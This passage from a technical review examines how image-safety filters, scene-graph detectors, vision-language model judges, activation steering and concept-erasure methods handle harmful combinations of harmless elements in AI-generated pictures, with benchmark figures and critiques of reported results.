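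The filter may also flag prompts because of single words. Fourteen of the 51 pairs are in the hate category, and many of those name a religious or ethnic group. A classifier that learned to associate such names with abuse could flag a prompt for the name alone, and the 35% false-positive rate makes this more plausible. TwoHamsters contains 11,702 prompts that each name one concept. Running the filter on those would show how often it flags an element alone, but Zhang and colleagues don't report this.

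A prompt filter is also no help with a picture that is already circulating, as Zhang and colleagues point out.

### Retraining on harmful pairs

Zhang and colleagues retrained two filters, MultiHeaded and PerspectiveVision, on TwoHamsters data. MultiHeaded's recall rose from 21% to 91% on familiar pairs and to 68% on unseen ones, while PerspectiveVision's rose from 25% to 85% and 70%, respectively.

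According to the paper's summary, filters, retraining and concept erasure all fail on unseen combinations. "Fail" is too strong for the retrained filters, whose recall roughly tripled on pairs they had never encountered. Some of that gain may come from familiar objects, though. Four of the 51 pairs include a wine bottle and four include a flame, so a filter trained on a burning school might recognise a burning city without having learned anything general about combinations.

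False positives could be a more serious problem. MultiHeaded's published F1 scores after retraining, 77.5% on familiar pairs and 57.7% on unseen ones, imply a precision of about 68% and 50%. Precision could not have been that low on the original test, where 92% of the items were harmful. At these levels of recall, even a filter that wrongly flagged every harmless item would have had a precision of about 90%. The test used after retraining must have contained a much larger share of harmless items, so comparing F1 scores before and after retraining is misleading.

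If the new test had the same mix as the main set of prompts, with two single-concept items for every harmful combination, the retrained MultiHeaded flagged about 22% of harmless items on familiar pairs and 34% on unseen ones. That would mean its recall rose largely because it became less selective. PerspectiveVision did better, with an implied rate of about 6% on familiar pairs. Its rate on unseen pairs can't be calculated this way because the paper's text gives no F1 score for them.

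### The same filters on ordinary unsafe pictures

A filter can score low on TwoHamsters and still be good at its intended job. In *UnsafeBench*, Qu, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested several of the same filters on about 10,000 pictures, some from the web and some AI-generated. They found the pictures by searching for terms related to 11 categories of harm, then labelled each one safe or unsafe by hand.

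| Filter | F1 score on ordinary unsafe pictures | Recall on TwoHamsters pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion filter | 0.785 (sexual content) | 0.0% |
| LAION's nudity detector | 0.738 (sexual content) | 0.6% |
| MultiHeaded | 0.292 (hate) to 0.757 (sexual content) | 21.5% |
| Q16 | 0.475 (harassment) to 0.784 (shocking content) | 52.9% |

The columns use different measures, but the first two filters' results differ too much between columns for that to matter. These filters detect nudity fairly well and catch almost nothing else. Their recall on TwoHamsters is near zero because of what their developers built them to find.

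Q16's purpose explains its results less well, because it is meant to detect hate. In UnsafeBench, it missed 30.6% of the hateful pictures and wrongly flagged 16.6% of the harmless ones. In TwoHamsters, it missed 47.1% of the harmful pictures but wrongly flagged only 1.2% of the harmless ones. UnsafeBench's harmless pictures came from searches for unsafe content, so many of them probably looked suspicious. If the harmless pictures in a real service were as hard to classify, and one picture in 1,000 was harmful, Q16's precision would fall from 4% to about 0.4%.

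Filters trained on photographs can also do worse on generated pictures. Q16's F1 score for hate was 0.641 on pictures from the web and 0.336 on generated ones. This may partly explain its poor recall on FLUX.1's pictures, apart from any difficulty it has with combinations of harmless elements.

GPT-4V, OpenAI's general-purpose vision-language model from 2023, had the highest F1 score in most categories. In the hate category, it missed only 14.4% of the harmful pictures but wrongly flagged 42.5% of the harmless ones. GPT-4V and Q16 both missed the same 58 hateful pictures, including some with Nazi symbols, so these filters can overlook explicit content too. Qu and colleagues also found GPT-4V slow and expensive, at about $20 and 50 minutes per 1,000 pictures. At that price, checking the 4 billion images people make with OpenAI's tools each week would cost $80 million. The cost helps explain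 why researchers kept using small classifiers.

### When Q16 decides what counts as harmful

Researchers often use Q16 to measure how safe a generator is, as well as to filter its pictures. According to Qu and colleagues, a common method is to count a picture as unsafe if either Q16 or NudeNet flags it. Together, the two had an F1 score of 0.665 on the categories they cover. *Hidden Dangers of Compositional Generation* uses only Q16 to decide whether requests involving violence, discrimination or self-harm succeeded.

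Q16 is a poor way to measure compositional harm. If 80% of a generator's pictures contained harmful combinations, Q16 would flag about 43% of all its pictures at the error rates reported in TwoHamsters, so the measured rate of harm would be little more than half the true rate. If a service had already used Q16 to block pictures, a researcher who used Q16 to judge the rest would find no harm at all, because the service would have blocked every picture that Q16 flags.

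The same errors can pass into new safety tools through their training data. *ShieldCLIP* (2026) labels a generated training picture unsafe if either NudeNet or Q16 flags it, and safe only if both pass it. Any harmful combination that both classifiers missed would therefore be labelled safe.

Using a second classifier is a partial remedy. *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026) measured unsafe pictures first with a commercial-style moderation service and then with a classifier called Unsafe Diffusion. Generators built on multimodal language models made more unsafe pictures than diffusion models did by both measures. This agreement makes it less likely that the ranking is due to a flaw in one classifier. But it can't reveal harm that both miss, and two classifiers trained on explicit content are likely to miss many of the same combinations. Having people label a random sample of the pictures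 that the classifiers passed would give an estimate of how much they missed.

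## Detectors that reason about relations in the scene

A detector that only identifies objects can find a child and a wine bottle in a picture but can't tell whether the child is drinking. Two newer kinds of detector also consider how the objects relate. One converts the picture into a list of objects and the relations between them, then classifies the list. The other gives a vision-language model the picture and a written policy and asks whether the picture violates the policy. Both can catch harms that fixed-category filters miss, but relations are harder to extract than objects, and vision-language models often detect a danger without treating it as one.

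### Turning a picture into a graph

A scene graph describes a picture as objects joined by labelled relations, such as "child, drinks from, bottle". The order matters, so "adult, hands bottle to, child" is a different graph from "child, hands bottle to, adult". Objects can also have attributes, such as "frightened" or "wounded".

Suppose a service forbids pictures of underage drinking. The same two objects then call for different verdicts:

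| Relation in the graph | What the picture may show | Reasonable verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Child stands beside wine bottle | A family dinner | Allow |
| Child holds wine bottle | A child clearing the table, or about to drink | Check further |
| Child drinks from wine bottle | Underage drinking | Block |

A table of forbidden pairs has to treat all three pictures alike. With a graph, an operator can write a rule for each relation, so a service for young children could also block the second row. In *SenBen*, Akyon and Temizel (2026) consider this a major advantage because platforms with different policies can use the same detector without retraining it.

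### Two systems for still pictures

*USD* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applied scene graphs to unsafe generated pictures. Its system runs three existing programs in sequence. OpenSeeD outlines the objects, BLIP describes visual content in words, and BERT, a language model, classifies the result. The test data were 1,300 hand-labelled pictures.

USD's F1 scores were on average 95.52% higher in relative terms than those of the filters it was compared with, or about twice as high. The system could also locate the unsafe parts of a picture. Editing out those parts removed 95% of the harmful content and preserved 76% of what the researchers call image consistency.

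SenBen is a larger collection, made from films, and comes with a small model that writes a graph in one step. Akyon and Temizel built both in four stages:

1. They took 13,999 frames from 157 films, using existing notes on when sensitive content appears. About half of the frames are sensitive.
2. Google's Gemini 3 Pro wrote a graph for each frame, using 25 kinds of object, 28 attributes and 14 relations. It also chose from 16 tags, such as violence and illegal drugs.
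3. Akyon reviewed and corrected the labels.
4. They trained Florence-2, a small vision model, to reproduce the corrected graphs.

Training a small model on a large one's output is called distillation. One difficulty is that words such as "stabbing" are rare in the graphs, which consist mostly of coordinates and punctuation. A model can therefore get most of its output right while missing the words that matter. Akyon and Temizel added a penalty for this:

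$$L = L_{\text{words}} + 0.1\,(1-R)^2$$

$L_{\text{words}}$ is the ordinary penalty for predicting the wrong text, and $R$ is the average probability that the model gives to the correct sensitive words. The extra penalty is 0.036 when $R$ is 0.4 and 0.004 when $R$ is 0.8. Leaving out the extra penalty lowered the model's overall recall by 3.4 percentage points.

The graph score below averages results for tags, objects, attributes and relations.

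| Model | Graph score (F1) | Tags alone (F1) | Time per frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.647 | 0.806 | 5.6 seconds |
| SenBen's small model | 0.428 | 0.594 | 0.7 seconds |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.404 | 0.658 | 4.6 seconds |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 0.362 | 0.608 | 9.0 seconds |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.340 | 0.469 | 5.6 seconds |

Gemini has an unfair advantage because it wrote the first draft of the correct answers. The graph score also requires a model to draw a box around each object, which disadvantages some models. Claude Opus 4.6 found only 8% of the objects by this standard but chose tags more accurately than the small model.

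Relations were the small model's main weakness. It found 24% of them, compared with 73% for Gemini, although it located objects better than Gemini did. If "drinks from" were as hard as the average relation in this test, the small model would miss it in about three pictures out of four. The graph would then contain a child and a bottle but no relation between them, and a rule about drinking would not flag the picture.

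A separate part of the small model predicts the tags directly from the image features, not from the graph, because Akyon and Temizel found that choosing tags and writing graphs required largely unrelated changes to the network during training. The model can therefore tag a frame correctly and still write a wrong graph for it, which weakens the claim that the graph explains the decision.

The small model had an F1 score of 0.847 at separating sensitive frames from the rest. OpenAI's moderation service scored 0.664, about the same as the 0.662 a filter would get by flagging every frame, since 989 of the 2,000 test frames were sensitive. Stable Diffusion's filter scored 0.472. The comparison favours the small model, which trained on film frames and SenBen's own tags, but it shows how poorly filters for explicit content handle ordinary scenes in which the sensitive part may be small or in the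 background.

Speed matters for a large service. Checking OpenAI's 4 billion images a week one at a time would take about 4,800 graphics cards running continuously with SenBen's small model, and about 37,000 with Qwen3-VL-8B.

### Relations that span several frames

A graph can also connect things that never appear in the same frame. If a video shows a man holding a knife and the camera then moves to a frightened woman facing him, no single frame contains the threat. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) extended USD's approach to such videos in *VSG-Safe*.

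Their system first outlines each person and object and gives it an identity that lasts for the whole video. An adapted version of BLIP then describes each one's attributes. Next, the system compares their histories to predict relations, including relations between people or things in different frames. Finally, a graph neural network, which passes information along the connections in a graph, classifies the result. It processes attributes and relations separately and then combines them:

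$$x = g\,x_{\text{relations}} + (1-g)\,x_{\text{attributes}}$$

The network sets the weight $g$ between 0 and 1. It can rely on relations for a threat with a knife and on attributes for a bloody wound.

These are the shares of unsafe videos that three detectors caught in Zhang, Jiang and colleagues' own collection:

| Detector | Everything visible in one frame | Spread over a continuous shot | Interrupted by unrelated frames |
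|---|---|---|---|
| Q16 | 84.4% | 21.0% | 28.3% |
| Qwen-VL, a vision-language model | 97.3% | 83.3% | 64.8% |
| VSG-Safe | 100.0% | 97.4% | 94.4% |

Overall, VSG-Safe had an F1 score of 97.6% on this collection and 78.5% on UGVD, an outside set of short, often blurry videos. Poor graphs may explain the drop, because blurry figures are hard to outline and track. The final classifier is probably not the cause, because accuracy on UGVD was similar when Zhang, Jiang and colleagues gave the same kind of graphs to BERT (74.7%) or GPT-4o (79.4%) instead of the graph network (77.2%).

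Relations seem essential to the system. Removing them from the graphs cut accuracy from 96.7% to 60.8%, when guessing would give about 50%. However, the researchers designed the collection so that about two thirds of the videos depended on relations, which made a large drop almost inevitable. The drop shows that the classifier uses relations, but not how often they are needed to detect real harmful videos.

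VSG-Safe took 0.124 seconds per frame. At that speed, checking every frame of a ten-second, 24-frame-per-second video would take about 30 seconds.

### What a graph leaves out

Even a perfect graph can miss a picture's meaning. A graph of one of the Bing pictures of 2023 would show a cartoon character flying a plane and the plane heading towards two towers, but nothing in those relations refers to the attacks of 2001. The software writing the graph could add the label "resembles the 2001 attacks" only if it already recognised the reference.

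The same problem affects symbols. A flag, a gesture or a number on a shirt may have a hateful meaning to one group and none to another, while the visible relation is only "man, wears, shirt". The graph often leaves out purpose too. "Syringe, beside, powder" fits both drug use and a nurse preparing medicine, unless the graph includes the nurse and what she is doing.

A graph of a finished picture also can't show what an edit removed, such as a warning sign on a beach.

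Labels also hide uncertainty. Once a program has labeled a dark bottle "wine bottle", a later rule can't account for the possibility that it might have held grape juice. A graph with probabilities would preserve some of this uncertainty, though the rule would still need a threshold.

### Judging a picture against a written policy

A vision-language model can work without the graph. The operator gives it the picture and a policy in ordinary language, and it returns a reason and a verdict. The policy might forbid pictures of children drinking alcohol but allow pictures of children at a table where adults drink. The operator can change the rule by editing a sentence, and the model can use its general knowledge of wine labels, historical events and family dinners.

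Zhang, Jiang and colleagues used Qwen-VL in this way as a comparison for VSG-Safe. Their prompt described what counted as unsafe, told the model to consider all the frames together, and asked for a reason followed by a decision. Its F1 score was 81.4% on their own videos and 52.1% on UGVD. It did well when a single frame showed the harm, but failed to connect events when unrelated frames came between them.

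The two designs can also work together. The researchers selected 42 videos that were difficult for vision-language models and added a scene graph of the earlier frames to the instructions. With the graph, Qwen-VL gave 40 correct verdicts, up from 18.

Some of the improvement may have come from specific rules in the new instructions, which Qwen-VL's original instructions lacked, rather than from the graph. Under these rules, for example, pointing a weapon at someone was unsafe and a controlled handover of a weapon was safe. Choosing videos that the models had already failed on also left more room for improvement than a random sample would have. A fair test would add the rules and the graph separately.

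Published figures from working services don't isolate this ability. OpenAI's prompt and image checks for ChatGPT Images 2.0 together caught 96% of rule-breaking test pictures. Based on their individual catch rates, they would have caught 97% together if their misses were unrelated. Two separate checks could therefore produce this result without judging the request and the picture jointly. The 96% is also a recall figure, so it doesn't measure over-blocking.

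### Harmless pictures with harmless questions

Most evidence on whether vision-language models understand dangerous combinations comes from conversational tests, in which a user supplies a picture and a question and researchers check the written answer. These tests examine an ability that a policy-guided judge needs, though they don't involve generating pictures.

*Safe Inputs but Unsafe Output* (2024) introduced one such test, SIUO, in which the picture and the text are both harmless and the right answer depends on combining them. In one case, a user asks for help with a post about eating 1,000 burgers in 24 hours. The tested model wrote an enthusiastic post without mentioning the danger. The paper lists three abilities a model needs: integrating the picture with the text, knowing the relevant norms and laws, and reasoning about the consequences.

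HoliSafe covers more combinations. *Reading, Not Manipulating* (2026) explains that HoliSafe labels the image, the text and their combined meaning as safe or unsafe, which gives five categories. The category closest to compositional harm has a safe image, safe text and an unsafe combination.

Xiao, Cui and colleagues (2026) ran both tests on several open models in *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models*. The table shows the share of unsafe answers.

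| Model | SIUO | HoliSafe: both parts safe | HoliSafe: only the picture unsafe | HoliSafe: only the text unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 46.7% | 56.7% | 92.5% | 33.3% |
| InternVL2-8B | 61.7% | 79.5% | 92.2% | 52.7% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 68.9% | 82.2% | 96.7% | 52.2% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 70.1% | 91.1% | 99.8% | 79.6% |

Among the three HoliSafe categories shown, all four models did best when only the text was unsafe and worst when only the picture was unsafe, even though finding the danger in the picture didn't require combining harmless parts. Part of the models' difficulty is therefore a general weakness in responding to danger in pictures.

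Larger models weren't clearly safer. Qwen3-VL-32B gave unsafe answers to 54.5% of the SIUO questions and Gemma 3 27B to 59.9%. The percentages suggest that the test had only 167 questions, so the differences between the larger and smaller versions could be due to chance. The strongest commercial models may do better than any of these.

High scores on HoliSafe are hard to interpret because a model can do well on much of it by noticing which questions sound suspicious. *What Does a Safety Label Measure?* (2026) asked 14 models to rank 1,400 of its cases in which the picture and text were each safe alone but the combination was sometimes unsafe. One model reached an AUROC of 0.914 using only the text. For seven of the 14 models, the text alone gave a better ranking than a score based on the scene.

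Palaskar, Gatys and colleagues (2026) tested classification more directly in *VLSU*, using a collection from Apple of 8,187 pairs of real images and texts. The pairs cover 15 categories of harm, with a separate label for borderline cases. Models were often more than 90% accurate at judging an image or text alone, but 20% to 55% accurate when they had to reason about the two together. These figures come from a summary in *VLSU Plugin*, a page from Promptfoo, whose testing software uses the collection.

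In 34% of the errors, the models classified both parts correctly but the combination incorrectly. In the other 66%, they misclassified at least one part. Better recognition of the parts might therefore prevent many errors, even in a test designed around combinations.

### Making models respond to the risk

Changing a model's instructions can make it more or less cautious without necessarily improving its judgement. When Palaskar and colleagues reframed the instructions for Gemini 1.5, an older Google model, the share of borderline requests it wrongly blocked fell from 62.4% to 10.4%, but the share of unsafe requests it refused also fell, from 90.8% to 53.9%.

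In *Attention Misses Visual Risk*, Park, Seo and colleagues (2025) found a similar problem with adding a safety warning to the request. They showed an older model, LLaVA-1.5-7B, pictures of ordinary items, such as a chair, and dangerous ones, and asked how to make them. The warning pushed the model towards refusing both. When the researchers also added a short written description of the picture, the model moved much further towards refusal for dangerous items than for ordinary ones. The description worked best together with the picture, so it did not simply replace what the model could already extract from the image.

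Park and colleagues turned this into a method called MoRAS. It compares the first few words the model would produce with a typical refusal, calculates a risk score, and adjusts the model's internal activity in proportion to that score. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, the attack success rate was on average 19.4% lower than with earlier methods that don't retrain the model.

Xiao and colleagues' method, SRT, also changes internal activity. Models usually refuse openly harmful text, so the researchers recorded Qwen3-VL-8B's activity when it did so and compared it with the activity when it wrongly answered risky combinations of picture and text:

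$$v = \mu_{\text{text}} - \mu_{\text{combination}}$$

The two terms on the right are the average activity in each case. Adding $v$ to the activity on a new request makes the model respond more as it would to openly harmful text. Xiao and colleagues chose a layer where adding $v$ raised refusals of risky requests much more than refusals of harmless ones. They then adjusted $v$ to preserve its effect on risky requests and reduce it on harmless ones.

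| Qwen3-VL-8B | Before SRT | After SRT |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answers on SIUO | 46.7% | 19.8% |
| Unsafe answers on HoliSafe, both parts safe | 56.7% | 19.4% |
| Safe and helpful answers on SIUO | 38.2% | 69.9% |
| MM-Vet, a general test | 64.4 | 65.0 |
| L-Bench, another general test | 95.1 | 94.0 |

The increase in safe and helpful answers is encouraging. If the two SIUO measures cover the same answers, the share that were safe but unhelpful fell from about 15% to 10%, so blanket refusal can't explain the gain.

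The evidence on over-blocking is weaker. Xiao and colleagues used all 217 MM-Vet questions as harmless examples when adjusting $v$, so they trained for the stable MM-Vet score. The L-Bench score fell by only about one point, but ordinary questions about pictures are an easy test of over-blocking compared with questions about a picture of a nurse with a syringe.

Too strong an intervention reduced Gemma 3 12B's general performance. Without the adjustments to $v$, unsafe SIUO answers fell from 68.9% to 11.4%, but the MM-Vet score also fell, from 62.8 to 56.0. With the adjustments, the MM-Vet score was 62.3 and 23.4% of SIUO answers were unsafe.

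### Seeing the danger, knowing what it means and acting on it

To separate the causes of wrong verdicts, Xiao and colleagues read 200 unsafe answers from Qwen3-VL-8B, half of them from SIUO. In 37%, the model seemed to overlook the risky detail. For example, it gave ordinary advice on inviting a friend to play a piano duet with both hands, although the picture suggested the friend might not be able to use both. In the other 63%, the model responded to the risky content without treating it as a risk, as with the burgers.

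These shares are approximate because the researchers based them only on the models' answers. A model can detect something and not mention it, so some of the 37% may not be failures of detection. The larger group also mixes two problems, since a model may fail to recognize that something is dangerous, or may recognize the danger and answer anyway.

The steering results suggest that models often fail to act on what they know. SRT gives the model no new facts about burgers or any other danger, yet it removed more than half of the unsafe answers on SIUO. The model must already have had enough information to answer many of those questions safely. General caution could explain some of the improvement, but not all of it, because helpful answers also increased.

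Perception errors are more serious for detectors that depend on relations. SenBen's small model missed most relations, and VSG-Safe occasionally mistook a remote control for a gun pointed at someone. A clearer policy can't correct a scene graph that contains the wrong object or omits who is drinking.

*EviSafe* (Li and Liu, 2026) offers a better way to tell these failures apart. Its test has 1,181 combinations of picture and text, and 2,452 variants that change the evidence for the danger. It checks the model's answer, the evidence the model cites, and whether the answer changes when the evidence does. For example, a variant of a picture of a child drinking wine could replace the wine with juice. A detector that blocks both versions is probably reacting to the child and the bottle. If it allows both, it has either missed the difference or failed to act on it.

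Cultural knowledge needs a different test, because a detector may describe every object and relation correctly and still miss the reference. Asking it what a viewer might associate with the scene, before asking for a verdict, would help show whether it lacks the knowledge or fails to act on it. Steering won't add knowledge of a meme that appeared last week, but an updated policy could.

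## Removing harmful combinations from the generator

Developers can also change the generator so that it no longer draws a chosen concept. Researchers call this concept erasure, and most methods target one concept at a time, such as a painter's style. CoGFD targets combinations. In its developers' tests, it made Stable Diffusion 1.5 much worse at drawing chosen combinations and only slightly worse at drawing their parts. An independent test tried CoGFD and eight other methods on a larger model. With each one, more than half of the prompts still produced the harmful combination.

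Erasure is most useful for models that people can download. A user can switch off a separate filter, but an edit to the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) stays in each copy until someone retrains that copy.

### Why erasing single concepts is a poor fit

A developer could stop a generator from drawing children with wine bottles by erasing the concept "child" or "wine". Erasing either one would also prevent harmless images, such as children's birthday parties, school photographs, or dinner tables with wine.

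Erasing a concept from an image generator rarely removes all of it and nothing else. In *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, Saha, Saha and colleagues (2025) applied six erasure methods to Stable Diffusion 1.4 and generated four images for each of 5,056 prompts. The prompts described 79 everyday objects, alone or with a size, colour and material, such as "small red wooden car". Objects that should have been unaffected appeared 92% of the time before erasure and 53% to 67% afterwards, with the largest drops for those most similar to the erased concept. Erased concepts still appeared for 23% to 34% of the prompts that should no longer have produced them.

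Erasing a broad category barely affected the specific things in it. After the researchers erased "vehicle", prompts for particular vehicles such as cars still produced a vehicle at least 91% of the time. Erasure also made the generator give one object's properties to another more often. With couches erased, a request for a blue couch and a potted plant could produce two blue plants. The second object took on the first one's property in 35% of pictures before erasure and in 52% to 61% afterwards.

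One of these tests resembles removing a harmful pair, because its target, "blue couch", joins a colour to an object. Models edited to erase it could no longer draw a blue chair. *Co-occurring Associated REtained concepts in Diffusion Unlearning* (2026) describes similar damage to things that often appear with the target. Erasing Van Gogh's style tended to remove stars, and erasing the tench, a freshwater fish, tended to remove the fresh water. Harmful pairs are an extreme case, since the things most closely associated with a child drinking wine are the child and the wine.

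Newer methods reduce some of these side effects. *Compositional Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Hierarchically Grounded Semantic Surgery* (Dai, Zou and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that edits the encoded prompt and leaves the model unchanged. It uses a database of word relations to identify, for example, a poodle as a mammal. Compared with the method it builds on, it cut the score for erased categories that reappear from 29.5 to 10.0 on Saha and colleagues' test and roughly halved the transfer of properties. It still removes whole concepts. A service could in principle apply the edit only to prompts that mention both a child and wine, but someone would first have to list that pair.

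### How CoGFD works

Nie, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Erasing Concept Combinations from Text-to-Image Diffusion Model*, wanted a generator that would no longer draw children drinking wine but would still draw children, drinking and wine. Erasing one phrase isn't enough, because "boys drink beer" expresses the same theme as "kids drink wine". CoGFD therefore starts by building a list:

1. The developer supplies a combination, such as "kids drink wine".
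2. GPT-4 lists related combinations and splits each into its parts.
3. A second GPT-4 agent reviews the list and sends back corrections until it finds no more errors.
4. The program picks one of the new combinations and repeats the process. Nie and colleagues used two rounds for harmful themes.

The result is a "concept logic graph", which connects the entries with three relations:

| Relation | Meaning | Example for "kids drink wine" |
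|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | Two entries mean the same | "children consume wine" |
| Inclusion | One entry covers the other | "child consumes alcohol" |
| Conjunction | The parts that together make up the combination | kid, drink, wine |

The review can prevent over-blocking. In one case, the first agent listed "youth drinks beverage", which would have marked a teenager with a glass of lemonade for erasure. The reviewer had it changed to "youth drinks alcoholic beverages".

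The second stage is fine-tuning, which means further training of the finished model. The program keeps a frozen copy of the original and measures how far the version in training has moved away from it on a prompt $p$:

$$D(p)=\sum_{t=T-\tau}^{T}\big\lVert \phi_\theta(x_t,p,t)-\phi_{\tilde\theta}(x_t,p,t)\big\rVert$$

Here $\phi$ is the network that predicts the noise, $\theta$ are the weights being trained, and $\tilde\theta$ are the frozen weights. $x_t$ is the noisy picture at step $t$, and the double bars measure the size of the difference between the two predictions. Steps count down from $T$, which is pure noise, to 0, the finished picture. $\tau$ limits the sum to the early part of the drawing.

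For a combination $m$ with parts $c_1$ to $c_k$, training tries to reduce this loss:

$$L=\alpha\,e^{-D(m)}+(1-\alpha)\,e^{\,D(c_1)+\dots+D(c_k)}$$

The first term shrinks as the model's behaviour on the combination moves away from the original, and the second grows if its behaviour on any part changes. Nie and colleagues set $\alpha$, which balances the two terms, to 0.1.

Before training, the two copies are identical, so every distance is 0 and the loss is $0.1+0.9=1$. If the distance for "kids drink wine" rises to 2 and the distances for the parts stay at 0, the loss falls to about 0.91. If the distances for the parts then add up to 0.2, the loss rises to about 1.11, which is higher than before training. Even perfect erasure lowers the loss by only 0.1, so a total distance of about 0.105 for the parts would cancel the whole benefit. With these settings, CoGFD protects the parts much more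 strongly than it removes the combination.

The loss pushes the combination away from the original picture without specifying a replacement, so the model might drop the child, drop the wine or draw something else. It also protects "child", "drink" and "wine" only separately, so it does not protect a harmless picture of a child standing beside a wine bottle.

### Why only the early steps count

CoGFD trains mainly on the early generation steps because they determine the image's layout. Training on later steps can change little except texture and detail. Nie and colleagues tested this by training on different parts of the process. The table gives CLIP scores, which measure how well the image matches the text.

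| Steps used in training | Combinations (lower is better) | Single concepts (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 33.1 | 31.4 |
| 0–250, the end of the process | 31.0 | 30.2 |
| 250–500 | 31.1 | 30.1 |
| 500–750 | 29.6 | 29.9 |
| 750–1000, the beginning | 22.4 | 29.8 |
| 990–1000 | 23.1 | 30.1 |

Training on the first quarter of the process lowered the score for combinations by 10.7 points and the score for single concepts by 1.6. Training on only the first 1% of the steps was almost enough.

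### What the developers found

These scores come from harmless combinations of an object and a painting style, such as a cat in the style of a sketch. They show that CoGFD can separate a combination from its parts, but not that it can remove a dangerous scene.

Nie and colleagues used the same collection to test how erasing a combination affects its parts. They erased 100 pairs of object and style, continuing each time until a classifier recognised neither in pictures of the erased pair. They then requested the same objects in other styles, and the same styles with other objects. After erasure with CoGFD, the classifier recognised 94% of the objects and 92% of the styles, compared with about 99% for the original model. After erasure with another method, SalUn, it recognised 92% of the objects but only 43% of the styles, so SalUn had removed the combinations largely by damaging the styles.

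For harmful scenes, the group built a test set called HarmfulCmb. It has ten themes, including underage drinking, underage smoking and drink-driving, with 100 prompts each. ChatGPT wrote the prompts, and people kept those that made Stable Diffusion generate the intended harmful scene. For each theme, the researchers gave CoGFD one prompt and tested the edited model on the other 99, with five pictures per prompt. People judged the 495 pictures. In all ten themes, CoGFD left far fewer harmful pictures than five other methods did.

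This is the strongest evidence for CoGFD, because people judged the pictures and the test prompts differed from the one used in training. But GPT-4 produced both the list of combinations to erase and the test prompts, so the two probably share much of their wording. The prompts also name the harmful act outright, as in "child holding a cigarette", rather than only suggesting it, as a syringe beside white powder does.

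### The independent test on SDXL

Zhang and colleagues tested nine methods on SDXL, using the ten TwoHamsters pairs with the most prompts. (Their paper gives the number of pairs as four in one passage but ten in the results.) Two of the methods change only the instructions. A system prompt adds general guidance to the request, and a negative prompt lists what the model should avoid.

| Method | Defence rate | Conditional defence rate | Both concepts drawn | Single concepts drawn | Unrelated pairs drawn |
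|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified SDXL | 22.8% | 6.2% | 81.3% | 95.9% | 88.5% |
| Prompt Slider | 24.4% | 6.5% | 79.7% | 95.9% | 74.1% |
| System prompt | 26.6% | 8.5% | 78.6% | 96.5% | 78.2% |
| RECE | 32.4% | 6.9% | 71.5% | 86.5% | 67.0% |
| Negative prompt | 34.1% | 9.8% | 71.4% | 94.5% | 71.8% |
| SPEED | 37.6% | 12.3% | 69.5% | 93.2% | 73.8% |
| CoGFD | 37.6% | 11.8% | 69.6% | 95.4% | 74.5% |
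| UCE | 38.6% | 10.8% | 65.7% | 93.1% | 70.2% |
| ESD | 39.9% | 14.9% | 66.9% | 93.3% | 71.9% |
| KSCU | 44.6% | 13.1% | 61.0% | 91.3% | 71.4% |

Even with KSCU, 55% of the prompts still ended in the harmful combination. CoGFD did no better than several methods for single concepts.

The conditional defence rate understates how well CoGFD works. If the edited model draws the child and leaves out the wine, the erasure has worked, but the rate excludes that picture because it counts only pictures with both concepts. The other columns are more informative here, and show that CoGFD lowered the share of pictures with both concepts by about 12 points and hardly affected single concepts. This is the intended effect, but the reduction is far too small.

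Zhang and colleagues conclude that erasure forces a severe trade-off between safety and usefulness, partly because every method seems to draw unrelated pairs much less often than the unmodified model, SDXL. But the 88.5% reported for SDXL looks too high. By the paper's definition, this figure should be the share of prompts for other harmful pairs in which SDXL draws both concepts. In the main TwoHamsters test, SDXL drew both concepts for 76.8% of all harmful prompts. It did better on the ten erased pairs, so its average on the rest should be close to 77% or slightly lower.

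If 77% is the right starting point, CoGFD lowered the score by two or three points, not 14, and the system prompt did not lower it at all. Results on the 500 harmless prompts with several concepts support this reading, since the model with CoGFD drew the requested concepts for 89.6% of them and the unmodified model for 89.8%. The higher starting point in the erasure test may be due to different prompts or settings.

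Some methods did make the generator worse at drawing harmless content. After RECE, it drew only 86.5% of single concepts and 80.6% of the harmless combinations. The paper says KSCU caused the largest drop in single concepts and unrelated pairs, but its own figures show larger drops in both for RECE.

### Why the two sets of results differ

The choice of model is one likely reason. Zhang and colleagues point out that most of these methods were designed for Stable Diffusion 1.4 and are hard to apply to SDXL. Zhang and colleagues also used default settings, whereas Nie and colleagues chose theirs for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and, in the test of objects and styles, kept training until the erased pair was gone. Longer training or a larger $\alpha$ might have removed more harmful pictures from SDXL, but it is unknown how much this would have harmed the rest of the model's output.

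The combinations also differ, because a painting style covers the whole picture, while a syringe and some powder are separate objects that a model can draw side by side. CoGFD also trains on short phrases from its graph. The TwoHamsters prompts are fuller descriptions, so their different wording may still lead the edited model to draw the scene.

The measures are also hard to compare. A CLIP score of 22.4 is an average similarity and doesn't show how many pictures still contain the combination. Zhang and colleagues counted such pictures but relied on an automatic judge. Running CoGFD on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with the TwoHamsters pairs and having people judge the results would show how much of the difference comes from the model.

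The SDXL results are probably the better guide for a company deciding whether to use CoGFD, because nobody could tune the settings by hand for each of the millions of possible pairs.

### Newer methods for combinations

*Selective Fine-Tuning for Targeted and Robust Concept Unlearning* (Mansi, Kori and colleagues, 2026) presents a method called TRuST. It finds the weights that most affect how well a picture matches the unwanted prompt, then trains the model to depend on them less. The set of most influential weights changes during training, so TRuST identifies them again after every step. A second loss term preserves the model's performance on ordinary captions.

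The researchers erased four combinations from Stable Diffusion 1.5, including "child drinking alcohol" and "drunk person driving a car". The CLIP score for the erased combinations was 21.1, compared with 31.3 for the original model, and the score for other prompts was 30.7. The faster version of TRuST needed 60 training steps and 15 minutes, compared with 150 steps and 30 minutes for CoGFD. Mansi and colleagues report that it preserved single concepts better. They criticise CoGFD for retraining the whole model, but Nie and colleagues say they changed only the cross-attention layers, which TRuST also edits. These layers link words to regions of the picture.

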